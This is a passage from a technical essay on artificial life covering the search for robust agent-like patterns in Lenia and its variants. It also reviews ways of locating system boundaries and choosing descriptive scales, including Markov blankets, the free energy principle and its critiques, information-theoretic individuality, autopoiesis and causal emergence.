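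The rule for the second channel combines ten kernels, each with its own growth function, and has 132 adjustable numbers. The search tuned 130 of these, along with the starting values in a square of 40 by 40 cells. Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024), in a preprint with the same title, describe the settings in detail. Their method belongs to a family called *intrinsically motivated goal exploration*, in which a program sets its own targets and keeps a record of everything it has reached. It works as follows:

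1. Try 40 random sets of parameters, and record where the centre of each pattern's mass is after 50 time steps.
2. Pick a target position on the grid.
3. Take from the record the parameters that came closest to the target without the pattern collapsing or spreading out of control. In four rounds out of five, mutate them at random.
4. Improve them by gradient descent. The computer compares the state after 50 steps with a small disk at the target, works out how each parameter affects the mismatch, and shifts all of them slightly to reduce it. It repeats this 125 times, or 15 times after a mutation, with new obstacles each time.
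5. Test the result on 20 arrangements of obstacles, add the average position reached to the record, and return to step 2. The loop runs 120 times.

The order of the targets matters because gradient descent cannot improve a pattern that ends up nowhere near the disk. Small changes to the parameters do not alter the overlap, so there is no gradient to follow. The program therefore favours targets slightly beyond the positions it has already reached. The left half of the grid has no obstacles and the right half has eight, so the search first finds patterns that stay together, then patterns that move, then faster ones, and finally ones that get through obstacles. Machine-learning researchers call such a sequence a *curriculum*. A run restarts from scratch if its first three targets go badly.

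Each of ten independent runs, or seeds, produced 160 sets of parameters. Hamon and colleagues then ran the resulting patterns for 2,000 steps, forty times longer than in the search, and applied three tests:

- **Holding together.** The total mass must be above zero and below 6,400, about a tenth of what the grid can hold. The average mass over the first 500 steps and over the last 500 must not differ by more than a factor of two. The matter must not form separate blobs too far apart to influence each other.
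- **Moving.** At some point in the first 1,000 steps, the centre of mass must be more than 100 cells from where it started.
- **Robustness.** The pattern faces 50 new arrangements of 24 obstacles, one of them placed in its path. Its score is the fraction of these runs after which it still passes the first test.

The preprint calls any pattern that passes the first test an "agent", even a motionless blob. The version published in *Science Advances* in October 2025 reports the same counts but calls these patterns "stable solitons" (localized patterns that keep their form). It keeps the term "sensorimotor agent" for patterns that also move and score at least 0.95 for robustness. This change brings the label closer to the criteria in the previous section, most of which require a system to do something as well as last.

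### What the search found

The search ran about 117,000 simulations and saved 1,600 sets of parameters. Of these, 486 produced moving patterns, and 261 of those reached the robustness threshold. Hamon and colleagues also tried 117,000 random sets, of which 30 produced moving patterns and 20 of those were robust. With about the same amount of computation, the search therefore found about 16 times as many moving patterns and 13 times as many robust ones.

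Nine of the ten seeds produced at least one robust pattern, but two of them produced 183 of the 261 patterns, and two others produced only one each. The number of robust patterns a run produces depends heavily on where it begins, even though the program discards bad starting points.

Hamon and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Patterns trained without obstacles moved faster but were much less robust, even compared with patterns of equal speed. When random mutation replaced gradient descent, the matter vanished or spread everywhere in most attempts. When the program picked targets evenly across the grid, it found only 110 moving patterns, because it spent most of its effort on targets it could not reach.

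Further tests used conditions that had not occurred in the search. The table gives the average survival rate of each method's ten best patterns, which are the patterns that moved fastest among obstacles, out of those that passed the robustness threshold.

| Test | Goal search | Random search | Found by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 fixed obstacles | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Obstacles moving 1 cell per step | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
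| Obstacles moving 2 cells per step | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Obstacles moving 3 cells per step | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Strong noise in every cell's update | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Strongest noise in the starting state | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Pattern shrunk to 15% of its width | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The goal search clearly does best against moving obstacles, though part of its lead may come from choosing the ten best out of 486 patterns instead of 30. It does worst when noise affects every update. Patterns that people found by hand survive that noise more than twice as often. Training the search's patterns to withstand collisions did not make them robust to every disturbance.

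Hamon and colleagues also put several copies of a pattern into one grid, although the search had used only one at a time. Some copies collided without merging. Others came together and travelled side by side, separating briefly at an obstacle and then rejoining. In a few cases, a collision produced a third pattern that behaved like the first two. Hamon and colleagues describe selected cases and do not count how often each outcome occurred.

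### Did the search supply the goal?

Hamon and colleagues rewarded patterns for arriving somewhere intact and found patterns that move and stay intact. A fair criticism is that the experiment shows only that Lenia contains rules under which such patterns form, not that agents arise unprompted. They concede part of this, writing that designing parts of the environment by hand was crucial in steering the search, and they regard a world where agents evolve without any outside search as a further step.

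The objection is right about where the rules came from, but it has less force once a rule is fixed. During a test run, the grid contains no target and nothing corrects the pattern from outside. The patterns also do not pursue the target used in the search, which was a position to reach after 50 steps. When an experimenter erased part of one pattern, the pattern regained its shape but moved off in a new direction.

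A body could also be hidden in the starting square, since the search tuned that too. This is unlikely for the best patterns, because they usually formed even when the test added noise to the starting square with a spread wider than the whole range of cell values. A simple disk of the right size, brighter on one side, also grew into the same shape. But many smaller or symmetrical disks died out, so the rule still needs a suitable starting pattern.

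The random trials are the best evidence against the objection, because neither the rule nor the starting square, which was pure noise, was chosen to produce a particular result. About one trial in 5,850 produced a moving pattern that passed the robustness test. A target therefore makes such patterns much easier to find, but they can form without one. However, people designed the rule's form and parameter ranges, and other ranges would have given a different frequency. Nobody knows a natural way to draw a set of physical laws at random, so neither count can be used to estimate how likely such patterns are in worlds generally.

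A later survey also had no target. In *Visualizing the Structure of Lenia Parameter Space*, Hudcová, Dušek and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 100,000 Lenia systems, each with a single channel and a single kernel. For each of eight kernels, they tested about 10,000 combinations of μ and σ. They started every system from 64 patches of random noise in each of nine sizes and followed each run for about 7,000 steps. They counted a run as stable if it entered a loop, which includes dying out, and as metastable if it kept changing while its centre of mass settled. Most of the runs that did neither contained moving solitons.

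In the systems that had solitons, small patches of noise usually led to a stable state and large ones to a metastable state, and the solitons were concentrated in a narrow region around the transition. This pattern was similar for kernels of many shapes, and the survey found solitons at parameter values where researchers had not expected any. The results show that movement arises without a target, but not whether the solitons are robust, because Hudcová and colleagues did not put obstacles in their way. The results also suggest that solitons are rare in random trials because they occur mostly near the transition, and that sampling only there would find many more.

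### Later versions of Lenia

In Lenia, matter appears and disappears as the growth function dictates. A pattern can therefore regrow a lost part without taking material from anywhere, which no organism can do. Plantec, Hamon and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-Lenia*, changed the rule so that the total mass stays constant. They compute U with kernels and growth functions as before, but treat the result as a map of how strongly each place attracts matter. Matter then flows over the grid with velocity

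F = (1 − α)∇U − α∇A

∇U points towards more attractive places, and −∇A points away from crowded ones. As the local mass approaches a critical value, the weight α rises from 0 to 1, which stops all the matter from piling up in one spot. At each step, the program moves the contents of each cell along F and divides them among the cells where they land.

Under random settings, Flow-Lenia mostly produces separate, localized patterns, whereas ordinary Lenia mostly produces an empty grid or matter that spreads everywhere. This removes much of the need to search for settings that produce localized patterns. But localization is also weaker evidence of individuality in Flow-Lenia, since a fixed amount of matter that attracts itself will often form lumps. Plantec and colleagues still had to optimize the rules to get particular behaviour, such as movement in one direction or up a chemical gradient.

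Flow-Lenia also lets matter carry some of the rule's parameters, so patterns that follow different rules can share a grid. When matter with different parameters arrives in the same cell, the cell keeps only one set, more likely the one that came with more matter. Patterns can thus convert each other's matter to their own parameters, which creates competition without an external fitness score. *MaCE* (2025) presents another, more general way to conserve mass in cellular automata.

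Lenia's patterns can depend on the size of the simulation's time step. Chan had suggested that they would persist as the time step shrank towards zero. According to *Continuous Game of Life* (2026), Lenia's gliders tend to become unstable and vanish in that limit, although gliders of other shapes exist if one reformulates the rule without clipping. Researchers should therefore check that a Lenia pattern survives a smaller time step before drawing conclusions from it about physical matter. The paper also proposes a simpler continuous model whose units move and copy themselves.

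Researchers are also changing what they search for. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life With Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2025) use large models trained on images and text to judge simulations. Their program can look for worlds that match a description, worlds that keep producing something new, or a varied set of worlds. They applied it to Lenia, the Game of Life, flocking models and particle systems, among others. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) uses a self-directed search like that of Hamon and colleagues, but looks for varied behaviour in whole ecosystems instead of single patterns.

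Such searches don't need a hand-written target, such as a position on a grid, but someone still has to decide which differences between worlds matter. *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules* (2020) argues that no single measure of interesting diversity is correct, because what is interesting depends on the observer and their motives. A model trained on human pictures and captions will tend to pick out patterns that look alive to people. Such a pattern can still fall apart when it first hits an obstacle, as Orbium often does.

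## Finding where the system ends and its surroundings begin

In most of their tests, Hamon and colleagues could count all the matter in a Lenia pattern's channel as part of the pattern, because each grid held only one. In a world with many patterns, or in a drop of pond water, researchers have to draw a line between the candidate and everything else, and where they draw it affects the result. A bacterium's swim towards food is an action on its surroundings if the system is the bacterium, but only a rearrangement inside the system if the system is the whole drop.

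A system can persist while its matter changes, so its boundary can't simply be drawn around a fixed set of material. A bacterium takes in food, expels waste and replaces its molecules, yet it remains the same bacterium. After eight steps, a glider in Conway's Game of Life occupies none of its original five cells. Researchers have therefore looked for boundaries in a system's statistics, in the information it carries into its future, and in the processes that keep it going.

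### Markov blankets

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket as a tool for reasoning about networks of uncertain variables. Write z for the variables inside a system, s for those outside it and b for those at the boundary. The boundary is a Markov blanket if

p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) p(z | b)

Inside and outside may be correlated, but someone who knows b learns nothing more about z from s. In a network whose arrows show direct influence, the blanket of a variable contains its parents (the variables that influence it), its children (those it influences) and its children's other parents. The other parents are included because, once a shared effect is known, learning about one cause changes what we should believe about the others. Rain and a sprinkler may be independent, but anyone who sees a wet lawn and learns that the sprinkler was off will suspect rain.

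Three variables with a joint normal distribution centred on zero are enough for a worked example. Their precision matrix, which is the inverse of the matrix of variances and covariances, is on the left, and the covariances are on the right:

```
precision            covariance
 2  -1   0           3/4  1/2  1/4
-1   2  -1           1/2   1   1/2
 0  -1   2           1/4  1/2  3/4
```

The outer variables, x₁ and x₃, have a covariance of 1/4 and variances of 3/4, so their correlation is 1/3. Each gives about 0.085 bits of information about the other. The probability density is proportional to

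exp(−x₁² − x₂² − x₃² + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃)

and no term contains both x₁ and x₃. Once x₂ has a known value, the expression splits into a factor for x₁ and a factor for x₃, which makes them independent. The covariances agree: what remains between the outer two after allowing for x₂ is 1/4 − (1/2 × 1/2)/1 = 0. The middle variable is a Markov blanket between the others, and the zeros in the corners of the precision matrix show it.

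Markov blankets are very common. In a chain of a thousand variables built in the same way, every variable and every stretch of the chain has a blanket consisting of its neighbours. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, point out that every snapshot of every microscopic element has one. In the Game of Life, the blanket of a single cell at a single step contains nine cells from the step before, nine from the step after and the 24 other cells in the five-by-five square around it. Those 42 cells separate the cell from the rest of the grid's history whether it belongs to a glider or to empty space. The blanket exists because each cell directly affects only nearby cells at the next step, so finding one is not evidence of an individual.

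### Friston's argument from blankets to beliefs

The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave the blanket a much larger role. Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, argues that any lasting system with a Markov blanket will appear to model its surroundings and to act so as to preserve itself. This claim is a version of his *free energy principle*, and the argument for it has four steps:

1. The system changes by a fixed rule plus random noise, and it settles into a steady state, in which the share of time it spends in each condition no longer drifts. Friston treats that share as a probability, p. He then rewrites the rule of change as a climb towards more probable conditions, though a winding climb, since part of the motion only circulates.
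2. A blanket divides the system's variables into external (ψ), sensory (s), active (a) and internal (λ). External variables affect internal ones only through the blanket, and the same holds in reverse. In a cell, Friston suggests, the membrane is sensory and the protein filaments beneath it are active.
3. Each internal state is paired with a probability distribution over external states, q(ψ|λ), which one can read as a belief about the outside. The *free energy* is then

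   F = −ln p(s, a, λ) + D[ q(ψ|λ) ‖ p(ψ|s, a, λ) ]

The free energy F is the sum of the *surprise*, which is large for conditions the system rarely occupies, and D, which measures how far the system's belief about external states is from their true distribution. D is zero only if the two match and is never negative, so F is never less than the surprise. According to Friston's free energy lemma, internal and active variables change in the direction that lowers F, which makes the belief accurate. The long-run average of the surprise is the entropy, a measure of how widely the system's states are spread. Action that keeps F low therefore appears to hold the system within a limited range of conditions, as an organism must to survive.

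Friston illustrated the argument with a simulated "primordial soup" of 128 subsystems. Each had a position and three chemical-like variables, which responded only to subsystems within a fixed distance. He recorded which subsystems had come within that distance of one another during the last 256 of 2,048 seconds and ranked them by how tightly they were connected. He took the top eight as the internal set and the subsystems that linked them to the rest as the blanket, which left 82 outside.

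The activity of the internal set predicted some of the movement outside. For five of the 82 external subsystems, the statistical link was stronger than any Friston found when he reversed the external record in time. The probability of this happening by chance was 0.00052. He also stopped the internal, sensory or active subsystems from influencing their neighbours' chemical variables. In each case the cluster broke up within 512 seconds, although it had held together when left alone.

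The break-up is much better evidence than the blanket, because it shows that the cluster's activity helped to hold it together. The blanket depends on a ranking by connectedness, which would produce a top eight in any soup, and Friston chose the number eight himself. He accepts that a system can have many blankets, as when an animal's blanket encloses those of its organs and cells. He guesses that living things have blankets of unusually low entropy, but adds that low entropy is not enough to distinguish them, since a petrified stone has it too.

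### Objections to the free energy principle

Friston identified the soup's blanket from which subsystems could influence which, but a blanket is defined by which variables are independent once others are known. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, proved that neither condition implies the other. One of their counterexamples has a single external, sensory, active and internal variable. The external and internal variables never influence each other directly, but the paper's figures imply a correlation of about 0.15 between them even once the sensory and active values are known. The correlation arises because both variables still carry traces of the sensory and active values from a moment ago, which the present values don't reveal.

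Biehl and colleagues then assumed both conditions and found that the free energy lemma still fails. For some systems no suitable free energy exists, and for others one exists but the belief need not be accurate. Friston argued that D must be at its minimum because its slope is zero. But the slope is zero everywhere, which means only that D is constant. Biehl and colleagues constructed cases in which that constant is arbitrarily large.

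Some later versions of the theory add an assumption that removes most of the circulating motion between groups of variables. Biehl and colleagues showed that, combined with the rule about direct influence, this assumption prevents the sensory variables from directly affecting the internal ones and the active variables from directly affecting the external ones. The four groups then form a chain, and the words "sensory" and "active" lose much of their meaning.

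Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how often real systems could meet the requirements. They studied the simplest systems that could qualify, which have linear rules, random noise and weak coupling. Even in these, the blanket and the restriction on circulating motion hold only in a very narrow range of parameters. Within that range, the effects of a system and its surroundings on each other must be symmetric, which is highly unusual in living things. They consider it unlikely that nonlinear systems would meet the requirements more often.

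Their second objection concerns what the free energy would tell us if the requirements held. The derivation treats the average rate at which a variable changes as if it were the rate at which its average changes. A small example shows the gap. Let an external variable y and a blanket variable b pull on each other, with independent noise of equal strength:

dy/dt = −y + b/2 + noise

db/dt = −b + y/2 + noise

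At steady state, y averages 1 at moments when b equals 2, and its average rate of change at those moments is −1 + 1 = 0. But b is falling at an average rate of 1.5, and the average of y for a given b is always half of b, so that average falls at 0.75. The two rates agree only if one ignores how b reached its present value and where it is going. Aguilera and colleagues compare this with saying that a population's actions maximize fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what any one animal will do next.

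Bruineberg and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), objected on philosophical grounds. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between an organism and its world. Finding a Pearl blanket doesn't establish a Friston blanket without further assumptions. For example, in a model of *E. coli* signalling that runs from food to receptors to CheY to tumbling, the receptors separate the food from CheY and tumbling. If a simpler model leaves out the receptors, CheY takes their place, although the cell itself hasn't changed. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, raise a related worry about beliefs, that even a simple feedback device fits the free energy principle if an observer supplies the model of the world it supposedly uses.

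### Moving the blanket with the system

Friston's response to Biehl and colleagues, *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, makes having a Markov blanket part of the definition of a "thing". A system without a blanket is therefore not a counterexample, because the principle doesn't apply to it. This protects the principle, but anyone looking for boundaries in a pond still has to work out which parts of it satisfy the definition. Defenders have also weakened the claim about inference, so that it holds only on average over many repetitions. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accept that Aguilera and colleagues found a real ambiguity, but argue that the group misread how surprise and free energy are related.

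A larger change was to apply the blanket to whole histories instead of single moments, an approach that *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) discusses in detail. Given the boundary's full history, the inside and the outside are two separate systems driven by a known input. This resolves the counterexample above, because the boundary's history includes the past states that influenced both sides. It also removes the need for a steady state.

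The repair works only if the inside and the outside don't both directly influence the same boundary variable. If they do, knowing that variable's history makes them statistically dependent again, as in the wet lawn example, because a change that did not come from one side must have come from the other. Friston's division into sensory and active variables rules out this shared influence, but Beck and Ramstead's more general equations allow it.

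Histories make blankets even more plentiful, so Beck and Ramstead add a principle for choosing among them: prefer the division that gives the simplest description of the whole system. Their program puts this into practice as follows:

1. It gives every measured element a label at every moment: object, boundary or environment. Labels may change, but an element cannot pass between object and environment without first being part of the boundary.
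2. It assumes a few hidden variables for each label, and the measurements of an element depend only on the variables for its current label.
3. It lets the object's variables and the environment's variables affect each other only through those of the boundary. The matrix that carries them forward in time has zeros in its corners, like the precision matrix above.
4. It alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the hidden variables. A Bayesian score rewards a good fit and penalizes unnecessary complexity, and the best of at least ten runs counts as the answer.

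The boundary can move because the labels can change. Friston wrote in 2013 that a candle flame cannot have a Markov blanket, since gas streaming from its surface destroys any pattern almost at once. Beck and Ramstead trained their program on 200 simulated flames burning along a fuse. The program usually labelled the burning zone as the object and its front and back edges as the boundary, and when a flame went out, the object disappeared. In some lower-scoring runs, it picked out the burnt part of the fuse instead.

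Results from other tests were less clear. One used Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that pass momentum along when they collide. An older method with fixed blankets always centred its object on the middle ball. The new program most often labelled the moving balls as the object, wherever they were. Its next most common labelling made the stationary balls the boundary, with the moving ball as the object on one side and as the environment on the other. In Particle Lenia, the program could use up to 11 objects to describe a cell-like pattern and used five: a disordered early state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. It did not identify the cell as a single object that persisted through these stages. When the membrane grew rotating arms, the program labelled it as a different object, and eight particles kept switching between labels.

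Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that their version assumes linear dynamics and can't be relied on for prediction. They also say that a good label is useful for prediction and for compressing data but has no special metaphysical status, which concedes much of what Bruineberg and colleagues argued. The success with flames doesn't help to find agents because, as López-Díaz and Gershenson object, free-energy methods cannot by themselves identify which systems produce their own boundaries.

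### Information carried into the future

Some biological individuals have no obvious boundary. An ant colony consists of separate animals, and a virus relies on its host's machinery to reproduce. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) wanted a definition of individuality that did not depend on membranes or replication, so that it could apply even to unfamiliar life on other planets. In *The information theory of individuality*, they propose that an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future, and that individuality comes in degrees.

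Suppose that S is the present state of a candidate system, E is the present state of its environment and S′ is the system's next state. The notation I(X;Y|Z) means the mutual information between X and Y for someone who already knows Z. There are three main measures:

- **Organismal individuality**, A* = I(S′;S), is how well the system's present predicts its future.
- **Colonial individuality**, A = I(S′;S|E), is how much the system's present adds to a prediction by someone who already knows the environment.
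- **Environmental determination**, nC = I(S′;E|S), is how much the environment adds to a prediction by someone who already knows the system.

A fourth measure, NTIC, equals A* − A. It is positive when the system already contains much of the information the environment would provide, and negative when prediction depends on combining information from both.

Four tiny systems show how the measures differ. Each has one bit of state, and both values are equally likely. In all but the third, the environment is a fresh coin toss at each step.

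| How the system changes | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps its state | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It copies the environment | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| It keeps its state, and the environment always matches it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It switches state whenever the environment shows heads | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Krakauer and colleagues associate a high A* with complex organisms, which contain both private information and information shared with their surroundings. They associate a high A with microbial communities, which depend more on continual regulation in response to the environment, as in the last row. A high nC suggests a pattern imposed by the surroundings, such as a vortex caused by temperature differences in a fluid.

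Despite the measures' biological names, a high score does not show that a system is a living individual. A stone's temperature predicts its temperature a minute later very well, so a stone among equally warm stones can score highly on A*. The scores also depend on how the environment behaves. In a two-unit simulation, Krakauer and colleagues found that strong dependence on a random environment registered as environmental determination. When the environment had a memory, much the same dependence registered as organismal individuality.

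Finding the boundary by comparing every possible division of n variables into system and environment would mean checking 2ⁿ − 2 divisions, as *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes, or more than a million for 20 variables. Krakauer and colleagues suggest moving variables from the environment into the system step by step, leaving out any that add no information about the future. But adding variables can never lower A* or A, so both measures are highest when the "individual" includes everything. They acknowledge that the measures cannot fix a precise boundary without a penalty for size, but they do not propose a specific penalty.

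*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* later applied these ideas with a stricter rule. It counts a group of species as an individual if the group predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and any addition makes the prediction worse. This rule gives a definite boundary, but it needs a measure that can fall as the group grows, and A* and A cannot. *Community First Theory* reports related measurements on dividing *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism. Early on, 97% of the cells were strongly coupled to their siblings. In the eight-cell phase, 27% had become largely self-determined, and some of the coupling returned before the next division. Every cell had a membrane throughout, so a microscope image of the cell boundaries would not show these changes.

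### The processes that make up a glider

Randall Beer worked from the Game of Life's rule instead of collecting statistics in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014) and *Characterizing Autopoiesis in the Game of Life* (2015), because the rule already determines what each cell does. He treated each application of the rule to a cell and its neighbours as a process, which may create, preserve or remove a live cell, or leave a dead cell dead. He then asked which processes depend on which others, a question that comes from autopoiesis, the theory that a living system continually produces itself.

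On this analysis, a glider includes the dead cells next to its five live cells, because it depends on them being dead. For example, between step 0 and step 1 of the cycle shown earlier, the cell at the left end of the second row comes to life because it has exactly three live neighbours. If the dead cell just to its left had been live, the cell would have had four live neighbours and stayed dead. The glider has 17 of these adjacent dead cells at every step, so it occupies 22 cells in total.

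Another 24 cells surround those 22, and the rest of the grid can affect the glider at the next step only through them. Beer's census of perturbations covered every combination of live and dead cells among these 24, so it had 2²⁴ cases. If nothing outside disturbs the glider, the processes at each step produce the arrangement of cells that the next step's processes need. After four steps, the same set of processes begins again, one cell further along. The glider's cells change, but its network of processes recurs, which is a simple form of organizational closure. Horibe and Suzuki give a compatible account, in which the glider determines the sequence of neighbourhoods each cell has without altering the local rule.

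The method gives an exact boundary, but it requires a lot of prior knowledge. Beer knew the complete rule and started with a pattern that people had already recognized. For a bacterium, the list of processes would include thousands of reactions, many of which also occur outside it. Closure is also not enough for agency, since the same analysis applies to the block, a two-by-two square of live cells that never changes.

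### Three answers for one glider

To compare the methods on equal terms, suppose a window of 16 cells follows an undisturbed glider, jumping one cell diagonally every four steps. The glider then cycles through the same four patterns within the window. The first two cells in the third row are both live at step 0. Only the right one is live at step 1, only the left one at step 2, and neither at step 3. These two cells therefore identify the step in the cycle, which determines every other cell in the window.

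Krakauer and colleagues' measure A* is then 2 bits for those two cells alone, because their present state determines their next one and all four states are equally common. Including the rest of the glider does not increase A*, so any penalty for size would shrink the individual to two cells. A block in a window of its own has only one state, so there is no uncertainty to reduce and A* is zero, even though the block persists perfectly.

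The same two cells also satisfy the definition of a Markov blanket, although they don't surround anything. Their values determine every other cell in the window, so any two groups of those other cells are independent given the two. A fixed ring of cells could be drawn around the glider instead, two cells thick so that no ring cell has direct neighbours on both sides. Given the ring's history, the history inside it would be independent of the history outside. But this would also be true on an empty grid, and the glider would soon travel out through the ring.

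Beer's answer is 22 cells. It differs from the statistical answers because it depends on what would happen if a cell had a different value, and observing an undisturbed glider provides no evidence about that. The dead cells at the glider's edge are always dead when its survival requires it, so they appear to contribute nothing. If the record included stray live cells repeatedly hitting the glider, the edge cells' contribution would begin to show in the statistics, and nC would rise above zero.

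The comparison also depended on a window that moved with the glider. Keeping the window on the glider requires describing the pattern by two macroscopic variables, its position and its step in the cycle, before taking any measurements.

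## Choosing the scale at which to describe the system

On an empty grid, a glider's position and its step in the cycle are enough to predict everything it does next. There are 15 ways to sort four microscopic states into groups, and 115,975 ways to sort ten, but only some of these coarse-grainings give a macroscopic variable a law of its own, meaning that knowing the full microscopic state would not help predict it better. Anyone looking for agents needs such variables because goals are usually coarse. For example, a bacterium that swims towards food reaches a region where food is plentiful, but the exact arrangement of molecules is different each time.

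### Lumpability

A Markov chain is a system whose next state depends only on its present state, with fixed probabilities. Suppose we sort the states into groups and record only which group the system is in. The chain is *strongly lumpable* if the groups also form a Markov chain, with the same probabilities wherever the system starts. This requires all the states in a group to have the same total probability of moving to each of the other groups. For example, if a chain has states a, b and c, and we group a with b, then a and b must be equally likely to move to c, but how the system moves between a and b does not matter.

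*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a standard model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule out of n moves to the other chamber with probability q. With 40 molecules there are about 1.1 trillion microscopic states, since each molecule may be on the left or the right. The number of molecules on the left, z, has only 41 possible values. It falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. These probabilities depend only on z, not on which molecules are on the left, so the chain is lumpable. When z is 30, a fall is three times as likely as a rise, and the gas drifts towards an even split.

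An even coarser variable, which records only whether more than half the molecules are on the left, does not have its own law. At the next step, it changes with probability 21q/40 if z is 21, but cannot change if z is 40.

A chain is *weakly lumpable* if the groups form a Markov chain for at least some starting distributions. In an example that Rosas and colleagues adapt, states 1 and 3 lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 2 and 4 lead to 3 or 4 with equal probability. States 1 and 2 form group A, and states 3 and 4 form group B. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of As and Bs looks like a series of fair coin tosses. An observer who sees only the letters can predict the next one no better than chance, even though the current microscopic state determines it.

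### Dynamical independence

Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, measure how far a macroscopic variable Y falls short of having its own law. Their measure is the *transfer entropy*, which is how much the microscopic history X reduces our uncertainty about Y's next value when we already know Y's history. Writing H for uncertainty in bits:

T(X → Y) = H(Yₜ | past of Y) − H(Yₜ | past of Y and past of X)

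A coarse-grained variable Y is dynamically independent if the microscopic state adds no information about Y's future beyond what Y's own past provides. The added information is zero for the number of molecules in a chamber and one bit for the letters A and B. The average position and total momentum of the stars in a galaxy are also dynamically independent, because under Newton's laws their current values are enough to predict their future values perfectly. Barnett and Seth expect that the vast majority of coarse-grainings are not dynamically independent.

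If the system interacts with an environment, they add the environment's history to both terms. This matters for an *E. coli* cell, because the length of its runs depends on the food concentrations it meets. If Y is independent of X, and a coarser variable Z is independent of Y, then Z is also independent of X. A system can therefore have several nested levels, each with its own law.

A variable can be dynamically independent without being interesting. Pure noise meets the criterion because nothing, including the microscopic history, helps to predict it. Quantities that never change meet it trivially.

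### Computational closure

Rosas and colleagues build on dynamical independence and try to separate these cases from interesting ones. They argue that a macroscopic variable with its own law is like software. When a computer executes c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b but not on the state of each electron in the transistors.

Their method groups histories into *causal states*. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The causal states and the transitions between them form an *ε-machine*, the smallest model that predicts as well as the whole history does. A macroscopic variable Z has its own ε-machine, made from the history of Z. It also has a υ-machine (upsilon-machine), which groups microscopic histories by what they imply for the future of Z. Rosas and colleagues define three kinds of closure:

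- **Information closure:** the microscopic history does not improve predictions of Z. This is the same condition as dynamical independence.
- **Causal closure:** the ε-machine and υ-machine of Z are equivalent, so Z's own history contains every microscopic difference that affects its future.
- **Computational closure:** merging states of the microscopic system's ε-machine produces the ε-machine of Z. The best theory of Z is then a simplified version of the best theory of the parts.

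They prove that information closure and causal closure always occur together. If Z depends only on the present microscopic state, either one also guarantees computational closure. Computational closure doesn't guarantee the other two, as the letters A and B show. The letters' ε-machine has a single state, which one can get by merging all the microscopic states, but their υ-machine has two, because states 1 and 3 have a different future from states 2 and 4.

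The ε-machine of pure noise also has only one state, and Rosas and colleagues call such variables computationally trivial. A less trivial example is a cellular automaton called rule 150, in which each cell in a ring becomes live if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are live. Each live cell affects three cells at the next step, an odd number, so the total number of live cells stays odd if it starts odd and even if it starts even. From a random start, the ring therefore stores one bit, whether the total is odd or even, although no single cell contains it.

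The Hopfield network, a model of memory, has a closed level of description that also has attractors. It consists of many on-off neurons, connected so that a few stored patterns are attractors. Each neuron's input depends only on how closely the network's current state matches each pattern. In a network of 1,000 neurons with five patterns, five measures of this match, one for each pattern, are therefore enough to give the probabilities of everything that happens next.

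These examples have known rules. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that ε-machines are difficult to estimate from data on large systems, and that their results support causal claims only if the microscopic description is complete.

### Effective information and causal emergence

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, makes the bolder claim that a coarse description can have stronger causal relationships than the fine one beneath it. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20 °C. The exact state of every particle in the room would predict this reading, but many other states would have produced it too, so that exact state was not necessary, whereas the room's temperature was.

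In 2013, Hoel and colleagues proposed measuring causal strength by *effective information*. An experimenter sets the system to each of its states equally often, and then calculates the mutual information between the state chosen and the state that follows. Suppose a system has four states. From any of the first three, it moves to one of those three with equal probability, and from the fourth it stays where it is. Set to each state a quarter of the time, the system is also in each state a quarter of the time at the next step, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. The three scattering states leave log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of uncertainty about what follows, and the fourth leaves none. The effective information is

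2 − ¾ × 1.585 ≈ 0.81 bits

If we lump the three scattering states into one group, each of the two resulting groups always leads to itself. Setting the system to each group half the time therefore gives 1 bit. Hoel calls this kind of increase *causal emergence*.

Critics object to the uniform interventions. Setting the system to each group half the time amounts to using the four original states with weights 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. With those weights, the uncertainty about the next state is 1.79 bits, and knowing the present state reduces it to 0.79, so the microscopic level also scores 1 bit. Any such gain must come from changing the interventions, because for a fixed set of interventions, lumping states can never increase the mutual information between the present and next states.

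The table gives the scores for both levels under both sets of interventions. The last column divides each score by its maximum, which is log₂ of the number of states at that level.

| Level | Weights | Effective information | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Two groups | 3/4, 1/4 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Four states | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
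| Two groups | 1/2, 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

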